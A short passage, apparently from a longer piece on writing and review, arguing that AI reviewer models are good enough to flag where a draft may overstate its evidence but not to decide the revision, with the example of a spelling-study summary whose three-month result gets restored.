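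Reviewer models are therefore reliable enough to suggest where a draft may overstate its evidence, but not to decide how it should change. A flag is most useful when it prompts the writer to check the source. For the spelling summary, that check would lead the writer to restore the three-month result. If the source fully supports a flagged claim, the writer should leave it as it is.
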